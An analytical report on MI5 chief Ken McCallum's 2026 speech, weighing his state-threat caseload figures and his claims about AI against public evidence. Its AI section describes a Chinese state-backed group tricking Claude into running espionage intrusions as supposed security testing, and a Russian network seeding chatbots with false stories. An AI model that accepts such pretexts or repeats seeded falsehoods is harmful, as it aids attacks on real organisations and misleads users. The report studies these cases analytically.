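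A journalist asked whether Iran could carry out a complex attack in Britain, perhaps with explosive drones. McCallum replied that Iran was held back by the limited skills of the criminals and other proxies it used there. He said nothing MI5 had seen in Britain in recent years was "anywhere near" that level, but the IRGC had much more experience of sophisticated attacks in countries closer to Iran.

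The allegations about Fairford support him. Iran's supposed agents parked three conspicuous vans where a farmer could see them, and one of the agents rang the police. The handler apparently had to direct them by phone and may not have told them what they were carrying. Such recruits are easy to replace but poorly suited to operations that need technical skill or nerve.

However, McCallum was describing what Iran had done in Britain, and it may be capable of more. Russia also relies on criminals, yet it managed a much more sophisticated operation at Leipzig if Germany is right about the drone there. Iran makes military drones too, and £70,000 might attract more capable criminals than the ones it allegedly hired. The main obstacle would be getting explosives and someone who could use them into Britain without MI5 or the police noticing.

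If the British and American prosecutors are right, Iran's proxies also achieved a significant result despite their limited capability. They failed to damage any aircraft, but the bombers that had been attacking Iran left Fairford within eight days.

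## October 2026: the claim of a new era and the quadrupled caseload

McCallum's argument for a "more contested era" can be reduced to three statements:

1. MI5's work on terrorism and its work on state threats are now of about equal scale.
2. The state-threat caseload has quadrupled in ten years.
3. The change is not a "temporary blip".

The two statistics describe MI5, but the conclusion is about the world, so the argument also depends on the premise that MI5 has more work mainly because hostile states are doing more. MI5 could also have more work because it hired investigators, got better at finding spies or began to look into things it used to ignore.

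### A new era for the second year running

In October 2025 McCallum had already said MI5 was operating in a "new era", according to the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*. He called it the biggest shift in the agency's mission since 9/11. The word "contested" appeared even earlier. MI5's text of his 2021 speech cites a government review that described "an increasingly contested world", and techUK (2024), a technology trade association, used the phrase "the more contested world that now exists" in its summary of the 2024 speech.

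McCallum was therefore describing a gradual change that he had been talking about for at least five years. This is consistent with his claim of a new era, since an era that began in 2022 would still be under way in 2026. But someone who read only the October 2026 headlines could easily have thought the change had just happened.

He also compared the change with the aftermath of 11 September 2001. Foght (2026), in *Britisk spionchef med dyster advarsel*, a Danish newspaper article, reports that McCallum remembered those attacks as a shock that changed the world, and summarises his message as history repeating itself. The comparison works for the effect on MI5, which is again moving a large part of its staff to a different kind of threat. It works less well for the cause because the growth in state threats, unlike the 2001 attacks, has no agreed starting date, so the size of the increase depends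 on the baseline year.

In his 2025 speech, McCallum called state threats "a second menace of equal or even greater scale" compared with terrorism, as quoted in GB News' *Britain needs to 'defend itself robustly' against Chinese security threats*. In his 2026 speech, he said that the two "operational missions" were "pretty much of equal scale". He was probably comparing dangers in 2025 and MI5's workload in 2026, although the statements, read literally, imply that state threats had not grown relative to terrorism and might have shrunk slightly. The workload comparison is easier to defend, because MI5 knows how its own staff spend their time.

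### How the caseload became "threats"

CNN quoted McCallum's sentence in full: "Over the last decade, our state threats caseload has quadrupled." Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, also reported it accurately, but several other journalists did not.

Anadolu reported a warning that "threats from foreign adversaries have quadrupled", which changed caseload to threats and left out the ten-year period. A photo caption in McElroy (2026), *UK intelligence chief warns of 'major shift' after Iran attacks military bases*, makes the same two changes and also singles out Russia, although McCallum gave no growth figure for any one country. The News International's *MI5 intelligence chief Ken McCallum issues stark warning over threats facing UK* (2026) gives the fourfold rise in threats as the reason MI5's two missions are now comparable in size.

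The mistake is understandable. "State threats" is MI5's name for a category of work, so McCallum's sentence still makes sense without the word "caseload". McCallum also offered the figure as evidence that the danger had grown, and the reporters who dropped the word drew that conclusion.

McCallum did not say that Britain faces four times as many hostile acts as in 2016, or that an attack is four times as likely, though saying that threats have quadrupled could suggest either. Nobody has published a count of hostile acts in Britain that goes back that far. McCallum does not appear to have given the number of cases either. A rise from 50 to 200 and a rise from 500 to 2,000 are both fourfold, but they would call for very different budgets.

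### What each growth figure counts

Since 2021, MI5 and the police have given several figures for the growth in their state-threat work. In a joint address with the director of the FBI in July 2022, McCallum said MI5 was running seven times as many investigations into Chinese activity as in 2018. In 2024 he reported a 48 per cent rise in state-threat investigations over the past year, according to Al Jazeera's *MI5 chief says Russia and Iran behind rise in assassination plots* (2024). In the summer of 2025 counter-terrorism police said their state-threat casework had grown about fivefold since the Salisbury poisoning. That October McCallum gave a figure of 35 per cent, which The Algemeiner's *UK Facing Growing Threat From Russia, Iran, and Terrorists, MI5 Chief Says* (2025) describes as a rise in the number of people under investigation.

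The last column of the table converts each figure to an average annual rate.

| Date | Source | Growth | What it counts | Period | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | MI5 | Sevenfold | Investigations into Chinese activity | Since 2018 | about 63% |
| October 2024 | MI5 | 48% | State-threat investigations | One year | 48% |
| Summer 2025 | Counter-terrorism police | About fivefold | Police casework on state threats | Since 2018 | about 26% |
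| October 2025 | MI5 | 35% | Individuals under investigation for state-threat activity | One year | 35% |
| October 2026 | MI5 | Fourfold | State-threat caseload | Ten years | about 15% |

Every figure shows growth, and it would be surprising if the direction were wrong in all of them. But no two rows count the same thing over the same period, so they do not form a series. The 15 per cent is an average over a decade and cannot be used to work out growth in the most recent year, so the sequence of 48, 35 and 15 per cent is not evidence that growth was slowing.

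Even the 35 per cent figure is ambiguous. Paton Walsh (2025), in *'A new era'*, describes it as a rise in the number of suspects investigated each year, which would include people MI5 investigated and cleared within the year. The Algemeiner's wording suggests it is a rise in the number of people under investigation at one time, which would also increase if inquiries lasted longer.

### Do the figures fit together?

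A caseload that quadruples in ten years grows by an average of about 15 per cent a year. The increases of 48 and 35 per cent were much faster. If both measured the caseload, it doubled between October 2023 and October 2025 (1.48 × 1.35 ≈ 2) and doubled only once more in the other eight years of the decade, an average increase of about 9 per cent a year.

On that reading, state-threat work grew slowly for most of the decade and then very quickly after 2023. This would fit the public record of Russian sabotage and the rise in Iranian plots. It would not show how the caseload changed between October 2025 and October 2026, one of the eight slower years. The caseload could have stayed flat that year and still have quadrupled over the decade if it grew by about 10 per cent a year between 2016 and 2023. News reports of the 2026 speech do not quote a one-year figure, although McCallum gave one in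 each of the previous two years.

But the 48 per cent is a rise in investigations and the 35 per cent is a rise in people under investigation, and the two can move separately. The Leyton arson was one plot, yet prosecutors charged eight people in the case. An embassy officer who meets a single informant gives MI5 two suspects. If the average investigation had four suspects in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, the number of people would rise by 35 per cent with no increase in the number of investigations. The 48 per cent would then be the only known increase in investigations over the two years. Investigations would have to have grown about 2.7 times over the other eight years, or 13 per cent a year, which makes the acceleration after 2023 much less sharp.

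The sevenfold rise in MI5's China investigations between 2018 and 2022 allows another rough check. Suppose the total state-threat caseload doubled between 2023 and 2025 and has not fallen since. The 2023 caseload was then at most twice the 2016 level. If the caseload was no higher in 2022, China investigations that year were also at most twice the 2016 total, so those in 2018 were at most about 29 per cent of it. Since state threats were a small part of MI5's work in 2016, the figures are compatible only if MI5 was doing very little work on China in 2018.

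### More investigators

The rough staff estimates given earlier imply that MI5 had the equivalent of about 570 people working on hostile states in 2018/19 and about 2,500 in 2026. On these figures, staffing more than quadrupled, growing slightly faster than the caseload. The number of cases per investigator may therefore have barely changed, and more investigators could in principle explain the whole increase in cases.

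Changes in MI5's capacity and priorities probably explain some of the rise in its caseload. An intelligence agency can open only the investigations it has staff to carry out, so weaker leads have to wait when capacity is short. In 2024 The Independent quoted McCallum on how to divide MI5's "finite capacity" between hostile states and terrorism. MI5 was also catching up from a low baseline, as the Intelligence and Security Committee had suggested in 2020. RUSI's *Terrorism is Less of an Existential Threat than Russia and China* (2022) similarly argues that Russia and China had been "insufficiently monitored" for two decades.

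However, a rise in hostile acts would also produce a rise in staff, because the head of an agency moves people to where leads are piling up. In an interview in late 2024, McCallum said MI5 had been forced to cut counter-terrorism work to make room for work on state threats. MCAC's *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024) quotes him as saying "We now face much, much more aggression from nation states". A successful bombing would end careers, so MI5 would be unlikely to take people off terrorism just to catch up on old espionage leads.

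The number of leads that MI5 receives and turns away each year would help to settle this, but MI5 does not publish it. If MI5 was rejecting as many state-threat leads in 2026 as in 2016, despite having four times the staff, demand must have grown at least as fast as capacity.

A fourfold rise in the caseload is also not enough on its own to support the "equal scale" claim. In the mid-2010s, hostile states took up roughly 14 per cent of MI5's effort. If nearly all the rest went on terrorism, and effort followed the number of cases, quadrupling the state-threat work would make the ratio of state-threat to terrorism work 56 to 86. State threats would then be just under 40 per cent of the total. For the two to be equal, terrorism work would also have to shrink by about a third, or each state-threat case would have to take more effort than before.

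The number of terrorism investigations does not seem to have fallen. Hull & Humber Chamber's reprint of the 2025 speech refers to near-record volumes of them. MI5 may therefore be doing less on each terrorism case, or more on each state-threat case. More work on each state-threat case would make sense, because a plot involving a handler abroad who uses encrypted messages, a middleman and several hired criminals takes longer to investigate than a lone knife attacker. Either way, The News International was wrong to present the fourfold rise as enough to explain the new balance.

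### Easier detection, new offences and more suspects

Hostile states have also started using methods that are easier to notice. Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, points out that MI5 stops most far-right terrorist plots because they take place online, where investigators can catch them early. Proxies may be easier to catch for a similar reason. A Russian officer who met one informant in a park every few months left almost no trace, whereas anyone, including MI5, can see an advertisement on Telegram, and the people who answer it tend to be careless. If Russia replaced one careful spy with ten careless criminals, MI5 would open more cases even if the damage to Britain stayed the same.

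The criminals are still dangerous. Using them as proxies turns some quiet spying into arson, so a rise in such cases can reflect a real increase in physical danger. But the use of proxies also makes the number of suspects a poor measure of that danger.

The National Security Act 2023 probably affected MI5 less than the police. Unlike the police, MI5 can investigate a threat to national security even if nobody has committed a crime, so it did not need the new offences to open a file. The Act may still have made some MI5 inquiries more worthwhile, because they can now end in a trial. The new law came into force in December 2023, and the 48 per cent rise covers most of its first year, so the timing fits an effect of the Act and an increase in Russian sabotage equally well.

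Prosecutions, which unlike MI5's own figures are tested before a jury, confirm that the threat is real but cannot measure how fast it has grown. Nobody could be convicted under the 2023 Act before it existed, so a chart of convictions under it for activity linked to a foreign state has to start at zero. Trials also lag behind events by a year or more, as in the Leyton and Fairford cases.

New laws cannot be the whole explanation for the larger caseload, because people were carrying out attacks and espionage for Russia that British courts could already punish. Roussev's group of Bulgarian spies began work before the National Security Act 2023 and went to prison under older laws. In the Leyton case, the jury convicted three of the men of aggravated arson, which was a serious crime long before the Act.

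### Independent counts of sabotage in Europe

The best evidence that hostile acts have increased comes from researchers whose counts do not depend on MI5's staffing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that it had counted 3 Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank based in London, looked more narrowly at sabotage of European infrastructure and found that it rose by 246 per cent in 2024, to about three and a half times the 2023 level.

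Two groups of researchers, using different definitions, found that attacks roughly tripled in a year when MI5's state-threat investigations rose by about half. Because MI5's staffing levels cannot explain fires in Poland or Germany, these findings make it hard to argue that MI5 was merely finding more of what had always been there.

The counts are small, and an increase from 3 to 12 could partly reflect a few governments publicising cases they would once have kept quiet. After the first few arson attacks, police and journalists were also more likely to suspect Russia when a warehouse burned down. Both groups' counts rely on press reports and official accusations, so they could share the same errors. They also end before the cyber-attack on Polish energy in December 2025 and the Leipzig drone of August 2026.

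They also cover only part of MI5's work. Neither includes Chinese espionage or Iranian plots against exiles, and most of the attacks took place outside Britain. The American count starts in 2022, six years into the decade McCallum was describing. It can support the claim that Russian violence in Europe has grown since the invasion of Ukraine, but can't be used to test the fourfold figure.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given a figure for incidents rather than caseload. Its estimate, which RUSI reported, implies at least 150 state-linked incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026. If the centre published that number every year on the same basis, it would be a better guide to the trend than anything in McCallum's speech, although better reporting by organisations would also raise the count.

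Hostile acts against Britain have probably increased a good deal since 2016, especially since 2022, but perhaps not fourfold. MI5 started the decade with few people working on state threats, so its caseload would have grown substantially as it expanded that work, even if Russia, Iran and China had changed nothing. If the expansion had doubled the caseload and a rise in hostile acts had doubled it again, that would produce the fourfold increase McCallum reported. Other combinations would too, and the public evidence doesn't show which is correct.

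MI5's claim of a more contested era does not depend on this split being accurate. Russia has invaded a neighbour, Western governments have expelled about 1,000 of its officials, and American bombers have left an English airbase after a suspected Iranian plot. These events are stronger evidence of a change in relations between states than a percentage only MI5 can calculate.

### Is the change a "temporary blip"?

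The claim that the change will last is a forecast, and past growth cannot prove it. MI5's history is a reason for caution. Hostile states took up perhaps 40 to 50 per cent of its effort in 1990, but within two decades the share had fallen to 3 per cent, which few people would have predicted in 1985.

Some of MI5's current work could disappear quickly if the conflicts over Ukraine and Iran ended in lasting settlements, because Russia and Iran would have less reason to attack aid warehouses and airbases. Chinese espionage would probably continue, because China's interest in British technology does not depend on a war. Iran's attempts to kill and kidnap its opponents in Britain might also continue, since they began well before 2026.

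McCallum is probably right that state threats will not return to their 2008 level, since three countries with different motives would all have to change course. State threats are less certain to remain half of MI5's work, because terrorism could grow faster. The terrorism threat level rose in April 2026.

### Does MI5 have an interest in a new era?

Adler, who worked alongside MI5 on and off for 20 years, is more sceptical about the agency's motives. He thinks its primary mission, besides defending the state, is to survive in a "cutthroat public spending environment". He does not consider MI5 apolitical, because its officers are essentially a type of civil servant. Announcing a new era that will not pass helps an agency argue for many years of funding.

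The criticism is partly fair. McCallum decides which figures to publish, and he has given a different measure in each of his last three speeches. Nobody outside MI5 can tell whether he chose them because they were the most informative or the largest. MI5's budgetary interest is a good reason to ask it for the same measure every year.

MI5's interest in a bigger budget is a weaker reason to think that the threat is invented. MI5 had to reduce some of its counter-terrorism work to free resources for state threats. That would be an odd choice for an agency that only wanted more money, because terrorism has been the most reliable argument for funding MI5 since 2001. This evidence is not decisive, since complaining about painful choices is also a way to ask for more money. The actions of other countries are better evidence. The German government gains nothing from MI5's budget, yet it closed a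 Russian consulate over the Leipzig drone.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has also tended to think the government was doing too little. In 2020 it criticised successive governments for underestimating Russia, and its 2023 report on China called the resources devoted to the threat "completely inadequate". The committee sees secret evidence and has no stake in MI5's budget, so it would have been well placed to notice if MI5 had been exaggerating.

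The headline of Adler's article contains a different complaint, that MI5 is "woefully underprepared" for a foreign terror threat. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about budgets, because being unprepared for a real danger would justify MI5's requests for money. Both criticisms could be right only if MI5 has enough money and is spending it badly.

The publicly known cases give some support to the charge of unpreparedness. The Leyton warehouse had already burned down when the police made their arrests, and at Fairford a farmer and one of the suspects raised the alarm. But this is a biased sample, because most of the plots MI5 says it has stopped are secret. In one known case, the police arrested Dylan Earl before anyone could carry out the plan against the restaurant in Mayfair.

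Farah Pandith, a specialist in extremism, largely welcomed the speech in her assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations. She criticised McCallum for saying too little about social media algorithms, young people and hate crime, but did not question whether MI5's statistics supported his claim of a new era.

### What Parliament can check

The Intelligence and Security Committee is best placed to test that claim. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it can examine the agencies' spending, administration and policy. It can also examine operations, but normally only after they have finished. Ministers can withhold some sensitive information, and the Prime Minister can have material removed from a report before publication. The committee has also complained that it has too few staff and depends too much on the Cabinet Office for them.

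The committee could still check the fourfold figure without details of any live case. It could ask for the number of state-threat investigations open on the same date in each year since 2016, and whether MI5 had changed its definition of an investigation in that time. It could also ask how many cases concerned Russia, Iran and China, and how many MI5 had closed because it found no threat. Even if the numbers had to stay secret, the committee could say publicly whether it agreed with McCallum.

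The committee could check the "equal scale" claim even more easily. For years it published the share of MI5's effort that went to hostile states, and a 2026 figure calculated the same way would show whether the two missions are equal in scale.

Other watchdogs can examine less. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees the warrants that MI5 needs for its most intrusive surveillance and can judge whether a particular operation was necessary and proportionate, but this oversight does not test whether threats are rising. The National Audit Office audits MI5's accounts, but the published version combines them with those of MI6 and GCHQ. The public therefore cannot see how much of the nearly £600 million in extra funding went to MI5, or how much of MI5's share paid for work on hostile states.

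## AI and hostile states: McCallum's claims and the evidence

McCallum gave a growth figure for MI5's state-threat caseload but does not appear to have given any figures for AI. His remarks about AI were general, and some concerned terrorists or AI itself rather than hostile states. Several news reports did not clearly separate these subjects.

### Who McCallum was talking about

| Claim | Whom it concerned | Already happening? |
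|---|---|---|
| AI is "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders | Anyone who attacks or defends networks | Yes |
| AI can produce propaganda tailored to each person | No particular group | Possible now |
| AI can improve reconnaissance and attack methods | Terrorists | MI5 has caught some trying |
| AI-enabled drones add "a new twist" | Apparently terrorists | Unclear |
| AI could change the danger from biological weapons | Chiefly terrorists | No |
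| AI might out-think people | AI itself | No |

McCallum's only claim about AI that plainly rests on MI5's own investigations is about terrorists. Constantin quotes him as saying "We've caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. Reuters changed "terrorists" to "potential attackers", a term that could include a criminal working for Iran.

CNN and Khanna also used "supercharging" differently from McCallum, who applied it to a contest between attackers and defenders. CNN opened its story with a warning that AI could supercharge threats from states and terrorists, and Khanna wrote that AI was supercharging Britain's cybersecurity "challenges". Both versions omit the defenders, and CNN's adds states.

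Hostile states take part in that contest, so CNN's inference is reasonable. But none of McCallum's widely reported remarks describes Russia, Iran or China using AI in a particular operation. MI5 came closest in an alert to universities two weeks earlier, when it accused a Chinese institute of funding research on AI and other subjects to help China's spies. If MI5 is right, China wants better AI for spying, but the alert contains little about how China uses the AI it already has. Most of the public evidence about that comes from AI companies.

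McCallum also treated AI as a possible danger even without a hostile state's involvement. He said people had "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are". On the same day, according to Constantin, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told MPs that more cases of its AI systems misbehaving might come to light.

### What AI changes in a cyber-attack

Hackers research a target organisation, write emails to its staff, write and debug software, and sort through the data they steal. Language models can speed up all these tasks. A hacker who speaks no English can use one to write a fluent message to a British engineer, and a small team can use one to search thousands of stolen documents for the few that matter.

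Security specialists call the extra capability someone gains from AI "uplift". AI might help a novice do something he couldn't do before, or help an expert team do its usual work faster and against more targets. Russia and China have had skilled hackers for decades, so they probably gain mostly in speed and scale. A criminal gang working for a state could gain more in skill.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws first. In July 2025 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in a widely used database program that only attackers had known about, in time to stop them exploiting it. The next month DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a competition for AI systems that repair software. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 per task.

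But a patch doesn't protect a machine until its owner installs it. Hospitals and water companies may use decades-old equipment that the maker no longer patches or that they cannot easily switch off. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) worries most about this weakness. According to RUSI, the centre thinks that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale across critical national infrastructure.

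That forecast could come true even if AI invents no new kind of attack, because the flaws are already public. Many organisations have escaped so far partly because hackers had too little time to try every flaw. If AI removes that limit, organisations that have put off replacing old equipment will suffer most.

In its May 2025 forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, but was unlikely to carry out advanced attacks from start to finish without human help before 2027. A case that came to light six months later was closer to full automation than many people had expected.

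### State-linked hacking with AI

In January 2025 Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* described how government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, the company's AI model. Iranian groups used it most, Chinese groups also used it heavily, and Russian groups used it much less. The hackers asked it to research targets, explain technical subjects, translate text and correct code. Google concluded that they were working faster but had not gained any new abilities. The light Russian use is weak evidence of restraint, because Russian groups may have preferred models that an American company could not monitor.

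That August, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that North Koreans were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large Western companies. Such jobs earn money for the North Korean government. Some of the workers could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. This is one of the clearest public examples of AI helping unskilled people do things they otherwise could not, although they were committing fraud rather than hacking.

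In November 2025, Anthropic described a much more serious case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers tricked the model into treating the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each attack.

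Anthropic said only a small number of the attacks succeeded. The Wall Street Journal put the number at up to four, or about 13 per cent. Claude's mistakes also slowed the hackers down. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so they had to check its results.

AI could have been useful to the hackers despite their low success rate. With it, they attacked 30 organisations and broke into four. Suppose that, working by hand, they could have attacked six in the same time and broken into two. AI would then have cut their success rate from 33 to 13 per cent but doubled their number of victims. Nobody has published how many organisations the group could attack without AI, so the real comparison is unknown.

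Outsiders also could not check much of Anthropic's account. The company did not name the victims, so it is unclear whether any were British. It did not publish the technical traces that security companies normally share to help others look for the same intruder. Some specialists thought it had exaggerated the importance of a case that made its product look powerful. But Anthropic had reason not to invent the case, since it was admitting that spies had misused its product for real intrusions.

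The best public example for Russia comes from the war in Ukraine, where in 2025 the Ukrainian cyber incident team found a malicious program that used a language model to write some of its commands while it was running. The team linked the program, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments identify as part of the GRU. Google later confirmed the finding and said it was the first time it had seen such a program in a real operation. The Russians seem to have been experimenting, since the commands were simple ones for collecting information and documents, and a programmer could have written them in advance.

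AI may also have played a small part in the attack on Polish energy infrastructure in December 2025. CERT Polska suspected that a language model had written part of the destructive software the hackers used against a manufacturing company. AI is not known to have helped the hackers during the months they spent inside the heat and power plant.

In February 2026 Google reported that state-backed groups from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were using AI more routinely, but that it had seen none make a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. Together, these cases support McCallum's claim that AI was speeding up cyber operations. The argument for a dramatic change depends heavily on the Chinese campaign against about 30 organisations.

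The evidence is incomplete because each company can see only what people do with its own models. A hacking service can download a freely available model and run it on its own computers, where no Western company can monitor it, and a careful service would probably do so for its most sensitive work. The published cases may therefore over-represent careless hackers.

The other gap is that most of these cases date from 2025, and AI models improved a great deal over the following year. The false passwords that slowed the Chinese group are a poor guide to how a model would perform in late 2026. Companies have also improved their monitoring, but that does not help against a model that a spy agency runs on its own machines.

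### What the NCSC's incident figures show

Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, reported more than 200 infrastructure incidents in the year to May 2026, about 75 per cent of them linked to states. His figures do not show how many of the incidents involved AI.

Even the NCSC may not know whether an attack involved AI. A fluent email from a language model looks much like one from a person who writes good English, and software rarely carries proof of who or what wrote it. The company that runs the model, if there is one, usually holds the best record of what a hacker asked the model to do. Investigators can sometimes infer AI use from speed, because no person can type several requests a second for hours, but this would miss a team that used AI only to prepare.

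The NCSC counted 18 highly significant cyber incidents in its 2025 review, up from 12 in 2024 and 4 in 2023. HSToday's *UK Cyber Threat Landscape 2025* reports a "50% increase in highly significant cyber incidents for the third consecutive year", but the 50 per cent applies only to the most recent increase.

The 2025 review also counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents among the 429 the centre handled, up from 89 a year earlier. The 204 figure covers an earlier period than Horne's figure of more than 200 and is based on severity, while Horne's is based on the type of organisation affected.

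Criminals caused some of the worst damage in that period. In spring 2025 hackers disrupted the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, and the police treated both attacks as crimes. The rise in serious incidents is therefore not a measure of state activity or AI use.

The NCSC could improve the evidence by recording, for each incident it manages, whether it found signs of AI and how confident it was. The count would understate AI use, but a year-on-year rise in the share of incidents with such signs would be more informative than any publicly available figure.

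### Propaganda: output and effect

State propaganda succeeds only if people see it and it changes what they think or do. A language model can write a thousand comments in the time a person takes to write one, but the number of comments doesn't show whether they had any effect.

There is good evidence of increased output. In June 2025, OpenAI's report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described ten operations that had misused its models. OpenAI thought four had probably come from China. Another, which it linked to Iran, wrote social media posts for fake accounts, some of them posing as people in Britain and Ireland. Some of the posts supported Scottish independence and Irish reunification. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told the American broadcaster NPR that using AI had not generally brought the operations more engagement.

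*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, 2025) compares a Russian-linked propaganda site, DCWeekly, before and after it began using a language model to rewrite other outlets' stories. The site, which posed as an American news outlet, published more articles on a wider range of subjects after adopting the model. The researchers showed articles from both periods to 880 American adults, who found the later ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. The survey did not measure how many people read the site or changed their minds because of it.

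Terrorist groups also use AI for propaganda. The Council on Foreign Relations describes an AI-generated newsreader in a helmet and combat fatigues, which supporters of Islamic State created after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue. Farah Pandith, who assessed McCallum's speech for the council, points out that any militant group with internet access can now produce highly personalised material. Hostile states can do this too, but AI changes less for them because they could already afford writers and actors.

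States may also be trying to influence people through chatbots. A Russian network known as Pravda published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to one American research group, although few people visited its sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, suspected that the network was writing for AI systems that learn from the web or search it. In March 2025 it tested ten chatbots on false stories the network had spread and found that the chatbots repeated them 33 per cent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found in their own test that only 5 per cent of answers repeated false claims. The results probably differ because the questions did, since a chatbot is more likely to repeat propaganda about an obscure subject, for which the network's articles may be almost the only source.

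Controlled experiments are better evidence of AI's power to persuade. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) gave 8,221 Americans real covert propaganda, GPT-3 articles on the same claims, or nothing. Agreement with the claims was 24 per cent among people who read nothing, 47 per cent among those who read the original propaganda and 44 per cent among those who read the AI version. GPT-3, which dates from 2020, was already nearly as persuasive as the human propagandists.

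*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test in Britain, in which almost 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Conversations changed opinions considerably more than a written message did. The model optimised most for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and more than a third of the effect of some conversations remained a month later. The most persuasive models tended to make many factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

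The experiment also tested something close to McCallum's claim about tailored propaganda. Giving the model personal information about the person it was talking to increased persuasion by less than one point on average. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had reached a similar result with written messages in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. In their test of 8,587 people, messages tailored to each reader's characteristics did not persuade significantly better than one good general message. AI can produce tailored propaganda, as McCallum said, but these studies suggest that tailoring makes it little more persuasive.

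Tailoring may matter more for espionage. Someone posing as an old colleague has to mention the right workplace and names, or the target will ignore the message. The political experiments did not test this kind of deception.

In all of these experiments, people agreed to read or talk to something researchers gave them. On social media, most people scroll past a stranger's comment or never see it. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked surveys of nearly 1,500 Americans to the Russian posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 presidential election. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to these posts, and most of them already strongly supported the Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful connection between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

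That campaign did not use modern AI, and a study of this size could have missed a small effect. But the campaign's main obstacle was getting the attention of people who did not already agree, and producing more posts does little to solve that. Pandith complained that McCallum said too little about social media algorithms. These algorithms determine who sees a post, so they may affect a campaign's success more than the speed at which AI can write.

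AI propaganda would be most dangerous where people start the conversation themselves. Hundreds of millions of people consult chatbots, so a state with influence over a popular one would not have to compete for their attention. In September 2025 an American government testing centre reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. Those answers could result from Chinese censorship law rather than a plan to influence foreigners, and the centre did not measure their effect on users.

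Average opinion is also too narrow a measure of harm, because a false story that leaves 99.9 per cent of readers unmoved could still persuade a few to attack a mosque or a synagogue. The evidence supports the claim that AI has made propaganda cheaper and can make a conversation persuasive, but not yet the claim that Russia, Iran or China has used AI to change British public opinion.

### Bioweapons: terrorists or states?

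McCallum said his greatest worry, that terrorists would use AI to develop biological weapons or even new pathogens, had not come true. Some specialists think states are the more immediate danger.

Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in biological weapons at King's College London, told The Guardian that the more immediate concern was states and well-resourced groups. Constantin quotes her as saying that AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs practical skill, as well as materials, equipment and a means of delivery that a chatbot can't provide. A state laboratory already has most of these, so better information could help it considerably, while a lone extremist with the same information would still lack them.

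Tests by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that examines advanced AI models, fit this argument. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the institute found models were getting better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. Biologists routinely design plasmids, small loops of DNA used to carry genes into cells, for legitimate research. An experienced scientist could correct the model's mistakes, but a beginner might not notice them.

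The gap could close as models improve, so McCallum has reason to worry about terrorists before there is a case to report. States also have reasons for restraint that terrorists may not share. An infectious disease could spread back to the country that released it, and others can retaliate against a government's territory and leaders. Lentzos's argument is therefore stronger on who could benefit from AI soonest than on who would be most willing to use the resulting weapon.

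### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

Claims about AI are hard for ministers to judge because many of the people making them are selling products or defending budgets. McCallum said the new AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) would "separate the bluster from the realities". According to Constantin, the centre is part of MI5 and brings together experts from the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the NCSC. Khanna reports that it will produce "all-source" assessments, meaning its analysts can combine secret intelligence with police information, technical tests and published research.

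The AI Security Institute can measure a model's capabilities but usually does not know who is trying to misuse it. The National Crime Agency follows criminals, the NCSC examines cyber-attacks, and MI5 knows what its suspects are planning. If the institute found that a new model could help with a certain kind of attack, AITAC could check whether any terrorist or foreign service had shown an interest in it.

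AITAC is MI5's third centre of this kind, after one for terrorism and one for state threats. It follows the model of the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which the government set up in 2003 with staff from the intelligence agencies, the police and several departments. Before then, different parts of government could reach separate judgements about the same terrorist threat. JTAC now makes a single assessment for all of them.

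Constantin reports that McCallum said AITAC would likewise give the government "a single version of the truth", because departments might otherwise offer competing views. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is responsible for the AI Security Institute but also promotes the AI industry, while the Home Office is responsible for preventing attacks. If each brought its own estimate of the danger, ministers could spend meetings arguing about whose was right, or pick the estimate that suited them.

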